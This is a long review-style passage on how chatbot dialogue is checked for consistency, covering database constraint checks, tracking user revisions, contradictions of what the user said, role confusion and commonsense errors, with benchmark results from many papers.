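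*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats consistency as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, possible values for each, and constraints on which values can occur together. A program called a solver searches for combinations that satisfy every constraint.

Here, each mention of a property or a number of results becomes a variable. Labruna and colleagues use six types of constraint. Some require mentions of the same thing to match, and others require the conversation to agree with the database. For example, suppose the database contains these restaurants:

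| Restaurant | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna | Spanish | Cheap |
| España | Spanish | Moderate |
| Beirut | Lebanese | Cheap |

The chatbot tells a user that there are three restaurants serving Spanish food. If *x* is the number it gives, the constraint is

*x* = number of restaurants in the database with food = Spanish = 2

The chatbot's value of 3 violates the constraint. The user then asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant, and the chatbot recommends Beirut, which it describes as cheap and Lebanese. The description agrees with the database, but the recommendation violates the constraint that the food must match the user's request. The solver finds the closest valid combination, which changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna".

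Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 conversations, each paired with a database. Half were consistent, and the other half contained values that a program had changed at random.

| How the variables were identified and checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing annotations, whole conversation checked together | 91.6% |
| Existing annotations, each turn checked separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o extraction, whole conversation checked together | 75.9% |

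Checking turns separately misses errors like the Beirut recommendation, which is wrong only because of an earlier request. Automatic extraction reduces accuracy even more. The method classified about 99 conversations correctly with the existing annotations but only 82 with GPT-4o's.

Even the 91.6% may be somewhat too high. Before the test, Labruna and colleagues removed about 10% of the original conversations as inconsistent, based on manual inspection and the solver's own results. This may have removed some consistent conversations that the solver would have wrongly flagged. Random changes may also be easier to detect than a chatbot's natural mistakes.

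*Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) used an earlier version of the method to check conversations in which a language model had filled in missing values. Only 15% were fully consistent. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-4o and o1 each reached only 14%, mostly because their values didn't fit the database.

### Telling a revision from a contradiction

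None of the six types of constraint covers a customer who first wants Spanish food and then switches to Lebanese. A detector that treats every changed value as a conflict would penalize the chatbot for following the customer's new request. The right way to update the record depends on why the claim changed:

| Kind of change | Example | What should happen to the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open correction | "I told you the museum opens at nine. That was wrong, it opens at ten." | Mark it as withdrawn |
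| User's update | "Please change the main dish to salmon." | Stop applying it from now on |
| Change over time | "We live in Leeds" in March, "We've moved to York" in June | Keep it with its dates |
| Contradiction | "The museum opens at nine", then "It opens at ten", with no explanation | Keep it and report the conflict |

Shil and Samui recognize updates by looking for words such as "change", "replace" and "instead" in the user's message. In their example, a user launches a coffee brand with a slogan about fuelling your day, then asks to change it to one about relaxing. The word "change" makes the program leave the old slogan out of the comparison, so the new one doesn't count as a contradiction.

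Keywords are a crude test because a user who asked for tacos earlier can change the request without using any of them, as in "Let's have salmon." The program also checks only the user's messages, so it can't recognize a chatbot's own correction. One of the six SKG-Probe sessions tests an update, but Shil and Samui give no separate score for it.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* required annotators to include clear signals in the text whenever they wrote an explicit revision by a user, but real users may be less clear. When new input conflicts with a stored memory, *PreCoMem* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the memory was wrong or has become outdated. It gives a wrong memory less weight and archives an outdated one. This distinction matters if someone later asks where the user used to live.

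Tracking claims also requires a record of the chatbot's own corrections. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) keeps a log of accepted revisions, and its scoring program doesn't count a changed answer as a contradiction if the log explains the change. The method depends on the rule for accepting revisions, and the paper acknowledges that a user can rewrite any of the chatbot's weakly held beliefs without evidence.

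*Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) describes a simpler memory, in which a new sentence replaces a stored one that it contradicts. This keeps the memory current, but a detector that stored a chatbot's claims this way would lose the evidence of contradictions, because each unexplained contradiction would erase the earlier claim.

### Evidence that systems can follow revisions

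The most detailed evidence comes from *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system for an investment assistant. The system separates decisions that a person can revise, such as a target price, from observations that were true on a certain date, such as a market level. It replaces an old decision with the new one and keeps the old one in a dated history, but adds new observations without replacing earlier ones.

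In one test conversation, an investor named Sarah values a company using a discount rate of 8.0%, then raises the rate to 8.25%. She later says she would raise it by another quarter point if bond yields reached 4.3%. The current rate is still 8.25%, because the second increase is hypothetical. A system that always took the latest statement as current would wrongly give 8.5%.

On 64 questions about revised figures, TrackMem scored 86.5% when Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the answers, compared with 73.4% for the best competing memory system. With another model, the scores were 84.4% and 80.5%, a difference of between two and three questions. Cheung and colleagues also chose TrackMem's settings using the test questions but ran its competitors with default settings.

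Plain search, which retrieved the 27 messages most similar to the question, found about as much of the relevant evidence as TrackMem did but scored 16.3 points lower on revised figures. Nothing in the retrieved messages marked which figure was current.

TrackMem still depends on correct extraction, and an error stays in the record until a later conversation corrects it. The commercial version at first recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's decisions. The developers then changed it to store a figure only if the user stated or adopted it.

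These questions test only whether a system knows the current value, so it could answer all of them correctly while treating every contradiction as an update. *MemOps* (2026) makes a related criticism, that several memory benchmarks test updates only through later questions. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) at least has separate questions for updated information and conflicting statements.

A model may also recognize a revision without following it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged the user's correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. Keeping a ledger of the current state didn't fully stop the old version from affecting their work. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined 649 errors that ten models made only after a user had revised a request. The replaced content reappeared in 201 of them, or 31%.

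A detector should keep checking after a chatbot accepts a correction. Suppose a chatbot says a museum opens at nine, accepts a correction to ten, and later tells the user to arrive for the nine o'clock opening. The record has to show that the chatbot withdrew its original claim; otherwise, the detector could match the new response to that claim and find it consistent.

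## Detecting contradictions of what the user said

When Finch and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ABC-Eval's labels in 2023, they found a specialized detector for self-contradiction to compare it with, but none for partner contradiction.

One reason is the training data. Research on consistency had mostly examined whether a chatbot contradicts itself, often by comparing its messages with a persona. DECODE, the dataset by Nie and colleagues, contains only self-contradictions, so a classifier trained on it gets no examples of one speaker misremembering what the other said. *CDCONV* includes some, but it gives them the same label as most self-contradictions.

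Partner contradictions are also harder to find by comparing two texts, because incompatible claims by two speakers are often just a difference between them.

### Recall, attribution and disagreement

To detect when a chatbot contradicts its user, a detector has to recall what the user said, attribute each statement to the right speaker, and distinguish misremembering from permissible disagreement, but systems fail at all three tasks.

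When a chatbot forgets what the user said, it often makes no false statement. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, a judge flags an assistant that asks for a confirmation number the user has already given. The question is sensible on its own, so a detector needs the user's earlier message to catch the error.

Attribution gets harder when a system stores facts from many conversations. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a test with 13,435 facts from ten conversations in a single store, where some speakers had the same name as someone in another conversation. When the system looked up facts to answer a question about one of these speakers, 54% of the resulting prompts included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner lowered this to 30%. A chatbot with such a memory could ask a user about a dog that belongs to someone else,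 and a detector with the same memory might miss the mistake.

In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) gives an example of the third problem from his own coding sessions. The user says they will return to a software framework and unify it some day, but today they need to escape a frustrating loop. The model answers "Got it", calls this the right decision, and offers a plan with no "later we'll unify". The model could have advised against unifying later, but it presents this as the user's own decision, when the user had decided the opposite.

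Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families and asked them to assess its quality. None noticed the reversal without hints. However, this is only one exchange, and Bensen alone judged the models' answers. Many of the models read the phrase as a warning against procrastination, which is not an absurd reading. Cases like this may be hard for human labellers too.

### When a chatbot takes over the user's identity

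Researchers have separately studied role confusion, in which a chatbot mistakes its partner's role for its own. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) measures it in a fantasy role-playing game where each speaker plays a named character with a short description. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a kitchen helper tells a hunter, "I'm just a poor hunter trying to make a living."

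They trained a classifier to identify who is speaking. It reads the setting, the character descriptions, the earlier messages and a new message, then picks the character most likely to have written it. The best version chose correctly between the two speakers 89.8% of the time. A version that could read unfinished messages shows how such a classifier uses names. In a conversation between a sea witch and a mermaid, it rated the two almost equally likely to be speaking after "Hey there", but after the next word, "Mermaid", it gave the sea witch a probability of 99.8%.

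Shuster and colleagues measured how often chatbots confuse their roles by collecting 100 conversations with each chatbot and having the human partners mark every mistake. The main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot that could read only the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it eventually could no longer read its character description.

| Chatbot | Responses with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
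|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, reading 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| BlenderBot, reading 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Also trained to identify the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Classifier picks the best of several replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Extra attention to its description and both names | 4.82% | 28.4% |
| Extra attention and classifier together | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| Human players | 1.34% | 5% |

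Letting the chatbot read everything did not help, so forgetting the description wasn't the main problem. Training it to identify speakers didn't help either, although it learned to pick the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time. A model can evidently identify whose turn it is and still write the other character's lines. The most effective single change was to make the model process its own description and both characters' names again while writing each word. Combining this change with the classifier cut the errors by about 65%.

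The classifier is less convincing as a detector. It judged about 12% of the main chatbot's replies to be out of character, roughly twice the share that people marked. If the two sets of replies were similar, about half of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every real mistake. Some lines, such as a greeting, could come from either character.

Role confusion is not a fourth kind of contradiction alongside self, partner and commonsense contradictions. Whether it is a self-contradiction or a partner contradiction depends on whom the false claim is about. Suppose the user is a nurse with a dog named Biscuit, and the chatbot has said that it has never owned a pet:

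| Chatbot's remark | Type of contradiction |
|---|---|
| "You told me you've never owned a pet." | Partner contradiction, because it attributes the chatbot's own statement to the user |
| "I've had a dog for years." | Self-contradiction, because the chatbot has said it never owned a pet |
| "My dog Biscuit loves the beach." | Both, because the chatbot also claims the user's dog as its own |
| "I'm a nurse too." | Neither, unless the chatbot has already named a different job |

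The kitchen helper's remark is like the case in the last row. The helper had not said what it did for a living, so the remark contradicted only the helper's assigned role. The 6.45% is therefore not a rate of partner contradictions, and the published counts don't show how many of the mistakes contradicted the partner.

### Role confusion in newer models

Large language models still make mistakes about who said what. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models from the Gemma and Llama families on word pairs. The model received both words of some pairs and generated the second word of others. It then had to identify where the second word had come from.

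When asked right away, the models always recognized their own words. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, so they attributed most of their own words to the user. Telling them after each answer whether it was correct removed this bias but did not raise their average accuracy. They were right about 57% of the time for both kinds of words, and guessing would give 50%. Lists of word pairs are harder to keep apart than the claims in a normal conversation, so these figures probably overstate the problem in chat. The direction of the bias still matters, because a chatbot that mistakes its own claims for the user's will make partner contradictions.

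In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, in which AI agents talking to each other drop their assigned roles and begin to mirror their partners. They studied over 2,500 conversations and found that this happened in up to 70% of them for some combinations of model and task. The rate was 32.8% for advanced reasoning models, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it. Requiring structured responses at certain points reduced the rate to 9%. These rates may not carry over to ordinary chat, because human users may keep a chatbot in its role better than another agent does.

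### Tests of memory for what users say

Most tests of whether a chatbot remembers its user consist of direct questions. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) separates questions about what the user said from questions about what the assistant said, such as which project management tool it recommended. The older benchmark LongMemEval makes the same distinction.

Models now do very well on the simplest of these questions. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 70 LongMemEval questions about facts a user had mentioned in one earlier session. The model answered 90.0% correctly when it read the whole history, and 98.6% with a memory system in which it keeps its own notes, linked to the original messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 70 correctly with the same system.

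Using a fact is harder when nobody has asked about it. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a popular new TV series. A good reply takes the exam into account, although the question doesn't mention it.

Language models wrote pairs like these, each with a remark and a later question. Li and colleagues removed pairs that a simple search could match by their similar wording. After people checked that each question depended on the earlier remark, Li and colleagues inserted the pairs into long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ordinary recall questions. An LLM judge decides whether each reply respects the earlier remark. The judge agreed with one human labeller about 80% of the time and with the other about 82%, while the two labellers agreed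 with each other 90% of the time.

The first results were poor, but two memory systems have since done much better. *T-Mem* (2026) stores each memory with cues for situations where it might matter. *JustMem* (2026) separates finding the relevant messages from deciding how closely to read them.

| System | LoCoMo, direct questions | LoCoMo-Plus, unprompted use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
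| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| JustMem | 79.6% | 62.6% |
| T-Mem | 80.3% | 74.8% |

These scores come from three papers, so small differences mean little. But the gap between recalling a fact and using it has narrowed from about 45 points to about 5.

### What a failed memory question shows

A wrong answer on a memory test is not always a partner contradiction. Suppose a user says that her sister lives in Leeds and later asks where her sister lives. "I don't know" and "York" both fail the test, but only "York" conflicts with what she said. (Under ABC-Eval's broad definition, "I don't know" might count too, since it shows that the chatbot has forgotten.)

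A right answer doesn't rule out a contradiction, either. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) points out that most memory tests explicitly prompt the model to recall something. A chatbot might answer "Leeds" when asked, but later plan the user's weekend there and remark that she doesn't know anyone in the city. LoCoMo-Plus comes closer to testing this, but a chatbot that recommends the TV series has ignored the exam without denying it, which is a milder fault.

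The chatbot can also often avoid the subject in free conversation. If 10% of its replies depend on an earlier fact about the user, it forgets that fact in 10% of those cases, and half of those lapses lead to a false claim, only 0.5% of its replies will contradict the user. The same forgetfulness would lower its score on a memory test by 10 points. None of these benchmarks also measures how often the chatbot contradicts its partner in free conversation, so there is no reliable way to convert one figure into the other. Although a low score on direct questions is a bad sign, a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot won't contradict its users.

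### Users who contradict themselves

Sometimes the user has said two incompatible things. If the chatbot relies on one of them, a detector that compares its reply with the other will report a partner contradiction. The detector therefore has to check whether the user's own statements conflict before attributing the contradiction to the chatbot.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* introduced a benchmark called BEAM that tests for such conflicts. It has 2,000 questions about 100 conversations written by language models, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. When planning the conversations, a model added contradictory statements far apart. At the end, a question touches on the subject of those statements, and the system has to detect the inconsistency and reconcile them. An LLM judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit for each point that a good answer should contain.

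The four models in the original paper scored between 0% and 5.3% on these questions, whether they read the conversation directly or used a memory system. It was the weakest of the ten abilities tested. Newer systems do better, but length remains a serious problem, as *HEAMS* (2026) found when comparing memory systems:

| Length of conversation | Whole conversation in context | Letta | HippoRAG | MilaMem |
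|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens (40 questions) | 27.5% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| 500,000 tokens (70 questions) | 10.0% | 31.4% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| 1 million tokens (70 questions) | 2.9% | 30.0% | 37.1% | 31.4% |

Poor recall alone doesn't explain the low scores. Fu and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna read the shortest BEAM conversations in full, and it scored 82.9% on extracting facts but only 25.6% on contradictions. The memory system that did best on contradictions, with 51.6%, did worst on extracting facts. A system can answer an ordinary question as soon as it finds one relevant statement, but to detect a contradiction it has to keep looking after it finds a plausible answer, and then withhold that answer.

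Some memory systems score far higher. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports 29 of 70 contradiction questions right, compared with 5 for Mem0, a widely used memory system. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) reports 78.0% on the 1-million-token conversations, and *Eywa* (2026) reports 93.2% on 70 questions, with at least half credit on every one. These scores show that the task is solvable, but the systems differ in more than their memories. Wontopos Tablet 2 used its own prompt for the answering model, and a prompt that mentions possible conflicts could change scores a lot.

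### New requests that conflict with old ones

BEAM's contradictions concern statements, but a user's requests can also conflict. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* gives the example of a user who wants a trip planned for his wife and kids, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He hasn't withdrawn the first request, but the new activities don't suit children.

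The paper's benchmark, UC-Bench, has 300 cases based on real conversations with chatbots. The cases average about three turns. In 127 of them, the user's last message conflicts with an earlier requirement without openly changing it. In 86, the user openly revises a requirement, and in the other 87 there is no conflict.

In a first test with 60 of the implicit conflicts, 16 models simply replied to the user. On average, they recognized the conflict in only 19.8% of their replies, and the best models reached 31.7%. The models then had to classify the same messages, given definitions of the three categories. They found 25.0% of the conflicts on average, and the best model found 53.3%. But GPT-5.5 did worse when asked directly, recognizing 30.0% of the conflicts in its replies and only 11.7% as a classifier. The models mistook most of the conflicts they missed for a normal continuation of the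 conversation.

A small model trained for the task did much better. Qwen3.5-4B found 12.6% of the 127 conflicts before training and 84.1% after training on 2,487 synthetic examples. Kimi K2.6, the best of the models not trained for the task, found 55.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 43.3%. The conversations are short, so the gains come from understanding what a request implies rather than from remembering it.

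The trained model's average recall implies that it also mislabelled about 21% of the messages in the other two categories. If half of those errors were false reports of a conflict, and 5% of users' messages in real use contained a conflict, only about 30% of the model's reports would be right.

### Why the right response is often a question

False reports would be a serious problem if the chatbot refused the request or silently changed the plan, but they matter less if it only asks the user. The jazz show may be for the parents alone, with a babysitter at the hotel, or the user may have forgotten about the children. The chatbot can't tell which from the conversation, but the user can explain in a few words.

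Whether the chatbot should ask the user what they meant depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If answering a question takes the user 10 seconds and a wrong itinerary wastes 10 minutes, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 60. Guessing may be better when the choice is between two recipes. This calculation leaves out how tiresome it would be if the chatbot asked about every small change.

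A chatbot doesn't need to ask about some conflicts, because the later statement clearly replaces the earlier one. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a new lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The user never says they have left Seattle, but a chatbot should probably update its memory and carry on. A leg injury that rules out cycling to work is harder, because the chatbot has to infer both that the old routine has stopped and that it may resume.

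The wording of the question matters too. "Who is going on the trip?" makes the user repeat something he has already said, which counts as a partner contradiction under ABC-Eval's rules. "You mentioned the kids. Is the jazz show just for the two of you?" shows that the chatbot remembers the earlier request and asks only about what is unclear. A detector that flags every question about a known fact would wrongly flag the second question.

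## Detecting contradictions of common sense

Speakers leave out what they expect everyone to know, so a detector of commonsense contradictions has to supply the missing premise. It must choose it from an enormous number of everyday facts, most of them irrelevant to the response.

### Supplying the missing premise

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, give the example of a client who wants a completely different haircut. The stylist suggests a shorter style to begin with and adds, "We can always go longer if you change your mind." GPT-4 marked this as a lack of common sense. A detector needs three steps to reach that verdict:

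| Step | Result for the haircut |
|---|---|
| Find the implied event | The stylist cuts the hair short, and the client then wants it longer |
| Recall the relevant knowledge | Cutting only shortens hair, and growing it back takes months |
| Judge plausibility | The stylist can't do what the remark offers |

Matching words would not help, because the opposite advice (start longer, then go shorter if you like) uses almost the same words and is sensible. The last step is also uncertain, because the stylist might be thinking of hair extensions or of a visit next year.

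People disagree about such judgements. Three members of the researchers' lab checked each of 200 GPT-4 assessments, which covered commonsense errors and several other kinds. Agreement between the three checkers was low, with an average kappa of 0.36.

### Comparing events with a commonsense model

*ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) automates the three steps for event commonsense, which is knowledge of how events relate, such as what people need before doing something or how they feel afterwards. It relies on ATOMIC 2020, a large collection of such knowledge in which each entry has a first event, a relation and a second event.

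A language model first extracts events from the chatbot's response and the preceding dialogue. It looks for 12 relations between events, one at a time, and outputs "None" if a relation is absent. Both events can come from the response, or one can come from the message before it. For example, when a chatbot that likes to paint says it needs an oxygen mask, the model should extract the tuple (likes to paint, needs, to get an oxygen mask).

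A second model, COMET, which learned from ATOMIC, then receives the first event and the relation, and generates ten likely second events, such as "to get a paint brush". Finally, a third model represents each event as a list of numbers, and a program measures how similar the extracted event is to each generated one. If *h* is the first event, *r* the relation, *t* the extracted second event and *t*₁, …, *t*₁₀ the generated ones, the tuple's score is

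*f*(*h*, *r*, *t*) = max { cos(*e*(*t*), *e*(*t*ᵢ)) : *i* = 1, …, 10 }

where *e* gives the list of numbers for an event and cos is the cosine similarity of two such lists. If the oxygen mask had a similarity of 0.25 to the paint brush and less to the other nine events, the tuple would score 0.25. The response's score is the average over all its tuples.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested ACCENT on 100 chatbot responses that three workers had each rated from 1 to 5 for event commonsense. ACCENT's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the average ratings, so they accounted for only about 9% of the variation. The best of five other methods reached 0.17. On responses from conversations between people and chatbots, ACCENT's correlation was about 0.22. The raters also disagreed considerably with each other, as one rater's correlation with the average of the other two was 0.58.

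Extraction causes much of the trouble. Only 31% of the relations the first model extracted were correct, and it extracted 55% of the relations that people had found. The correlation rose to 0.42 when people extracted the tuples.

Some replies contradict common sense only because of the previous message. In one test conversation, a user says they had an accident, and the chatbot calls this "the most beautiful thing". When Ghazarian and colleagues trained the extractor without tuples that link the response to the previous message, the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.19.

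Large language models can now do more of this work. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which these models wrote new turns for 200 partial dialogues, based on up to 12 ATOMIC relations. An automatic method then evaluated the turns.

### Why a low score is not yet a contradiction

ACCENT produces a numerical score, but detecting a contradiction requires a yes-or-no decision. Finch and colleagues noted in 2023 that such scores need a threshold or an additional classifier to detect contradictions. Three published examples show why a threshold is hard to choose. The human ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

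| Previous message | Response | Human rating | ACCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the speaker is ready | Ready for the marathon, and running a half marathon in a few weeks | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Likes pizza with meat and hates vegetables | Praises the user for eating so healthily | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Had an accident | Calls it the most beautiful thing | 0.27 | 0.23 |

ACCENT gives a response a score of 0.5 when the extractor finds no tuple in it. A threshold above 0.5 would therefore flag every response without a recognizable event, and a lower threshold would pass all of them, including absurd ones.

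Averaging can also hide an error. A response whose tuples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would average 0.63, slightly more than the marathon reply, even if the third tuple were nonsense. A detector would do better to use the lowest tuple score.

A more basic problem is that the score measures how expected an event is, and unexpected events are often possible. Someone who paints with spray cans has good reason to wear a mask, but COMET may not include one in its ten guesses. Conversely, "to feel happy" and "to feel unhappy" can have similar representations because they share a subject and most of their words, so an absurd reaction might get a high score.

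ACCENT ranked the three chatbots in its test in the same order as people did. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three chatbots would match people's ranking one time in six.

### Rewriting a reply so that it stops making sense

Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *CRoW*, turned the problem into a yes-or-no question by asking whether a reply can plausibly follow a conversation. *CRoW* covers six language tasks, including dialogue. For the dialogue task, they took conversations in which experts had already noted a piece of commonsense knowledge connecting two turns. Crowd workers then rewrote the final turn under four conditions:

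- It differs from the original by at most five words.
- It directly violates the noted knowledge.
- It is implausible as a reply.
- It stays relevant to the conversation.

In one conversation, a customer asks whether he can buy brandy tax free. A worker rewrote the reply as "Yes. This is not a duty-free shop," which contradicts the noted commonsense fact that a duty-free shop sells things tax free. Three other workers checked each rewritten turn, and if at least two accepted it, experts gave it a final check.

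The second and third conditions differ because much of the knowledge in a conversation is specific to it. Suppose someone says their birthday party will be at their uncle's house. Changing "uncle's" to "friend's" violates the noted knowledge about this party, but the reply still makes sense. To make it implausible, the worker has to violate the more general knowledge that parties happen at people's houses. Workers also had to avoid replies that were absurd on their own, since a model could reject those without reading the conversation.

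The dialogue task has 1,169 conversations and 3,548 final turns, about three per conversation. The table shows F1 averaged over plausible and implausible replies, and the share of conversations in which a model judged every reply correctly.

| Judge | Average F1 | All replies to a conversation right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 36.5% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 70.4% | 42.0% |
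| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 55.3% | 22.8% |
| Human experts | 87.0% | 86.9% |

The gap in the last column probably exaggerates the experts' advantage. They judged only 100 examples per task. If these were single replies drawn at random, nearly all came from different conversations, so the stricter measure was hardly stricter for the experts. This would explain why their two scores are almost equal. The experts could also discuss their disagreements before answering. GPT-4 trailed them by about 15 points on F1, which is the fairer comparison.

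Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 much worse at detecting contradictions of common sense. In many of the cases that Ismayilzada and colleagues examined, it checked only whether the reply was on topic, or it invented an excuse for the reply, such as sarcasm. Almost any absurd remark could be sarcastic, so a detector that accepts every possible excuse will find few contradictions.

A lack of knowledge was not GPT-4's main problem. When Ismayilzada and colleagues added the noted knowledge to the prompt, GPT-4's average F1 over all six tasks rose only from 72.7% to 74.5%. When the model also reasoned step by step, adding the knowledge raised its average F1 from 72.3% to 76.9%.

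### Finding the phrase that conflicts

*CORECODE* (Shi, You and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can find the words that make a conversation implausible, rather than only judge whether it is plausible. Annotators marked 76,787 pieces of commonsense knowledge in 19,700 Chinese conversations. For each one, they chose a phrase from the conversation and wrote two replacements that conflict with common sense. One changes only a word or two, and the other changes as much of the phrase as possible.

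Shi and colleagues used these phrases for two tasks. In the first, a model is given a conversation with a blank and chooses between the original phrase and the two bad replacements. The 2023 version of ChatGPT chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In the second, the conversation contains a bad phrase, and the model has to quote it. ChatGPT quoted exactly the right words in only 2.1% of cases, and its F1 for overlapping words was 10.4%.

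Requiring exact quotation is a strict test, but ChatGPT's F1 is low even allowing for that. The phrases to be quoted average about 5 tokens, and the messages about 26. A model that always quoted the whole message containing the error would have about 19% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 32%. ChatGPT must often have quoted the wrong passage, or quoted the right one but surrounded it with a long explanation.

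The first task shows the model where to look and gives it a sensible alternative. In the second, the model has to search a conversation of about 19 messages for an error, but the task guarantees that there is one. A detector in real use would also have to decide whether the conversation contains an error at all.

Training on *CORECODE* helped two smaller models considerably. Their F1 for finding the phrase kept rising as Shi and colleagues added training examples, up to the maximum of 10,000. But part of the gain on the multiple-choice tasks was superficial, because accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the options or labelled them with numbers instead of letters. On one task, BLOOM had learned to favour option "b" because "b" was often the right answer in its training data.

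### Errors in dialogue that a model wrote

*CRoW* and *CORECODE* contain errors that people wrote on purpose. *Soda-Eval* instead looks for errors that GPT-3.5 made in SODA, a collection of 1.5 million dialogues in which the model wrote both speakers' lines. Mendonça and colleagues first analyzed 100 of these dialogues by hand. They regrouped the labels in ABC-Eval and compared their results with those for its four older chatbots.

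| Problem | GPT-3.5 dialogues | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence (mainly self and partner contradictions) | 14% | 15% |
| Lack of common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Lack of relevance | 0% | 48% |

The GPT-3.5 dialogues had about as many self-contradictions as partner contradictions. In one dialogue, a speaker who is moving out of the country says the two friends will still be close together. The commonsense errors included spoiling a surprise party. About half the cases with a commonsense error also had a coherence error.

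On these figures alone, the drop from 28% to 12% may not reflect any improvement in common sense. The 28% includes ABC-Eval's separate label for incorrect facts, and Finch and colleagues reported about 15 to 20% for commonsense contradictions alone. The 12% comes from a sample of only 100, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 20%.

The counts may also use different units. The rates for the older chatbots are shares of responses. *Soda-Eval* describes a sample of 100 dialogues but also refers to its results as shares of responses. If 12% is the share of dialogues with an error, the rate per response is much lower. GPT-3.5's task was also easier than the older chatbots', because it wrote each dialogue all at once from a short story and never had to answer a real person.

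Mendonça and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 122,648 responses from 10,000 of the longest dialogues. It flagged a coherence problem in 6.9% of the responses, more than any other kind of problem. Unengaging replies came second at 6.5%, so it must have flagged a lack of common sense in fewer than 6.5%.

In the human check, a majority of the three annotators upheld 77% of GPT-4's coherence flags and 73% of its commonsense flags, though there were only about 15 commonsense flags. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were false alarms, but the majority also rejected its verdict on about 8% of the responses it had not flagged. Rates based on GPT-4's flags therefore include some wrongly flagged responses and omit some real errors, and neither number is known precisely enough to correct the rates. They are good evidence that both kinds of error persisted in GPT-3.5's dialogues, but not of how much rarer the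 errors had become.

### The car wash and other requests that can't work

Newer tests are often requests for advice that leave a premise unstated. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the best-known example to a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

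In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of a similar question. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changing the goal, the only clue that the car has to come along, had smaller and less consistent effects, so the models' answers depended mostly on distance.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests, each with a hidden impossibility and numbers that invite a calculation. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, refuel an electric car at a petrol station, or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The right response points out the problem and doesn't offer a plan that ignores it. The table shows results for five of the models.

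| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Noticed the problem but went ahead | Went ahead without objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

GLM-5.1 noticed or objected to the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, in roughly 70% of the requests, but in more than half of those it then helped anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant knowledge in cases like these, without the original task, the models could often supply it. As with GPT-4 in *CRoW*, their main difficulty was using what they knew.

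Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those whose impossible idea it detected too easily, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The impossible idea also comes from the user, and accepting it is a different mistake from producing nonsense unprompted.

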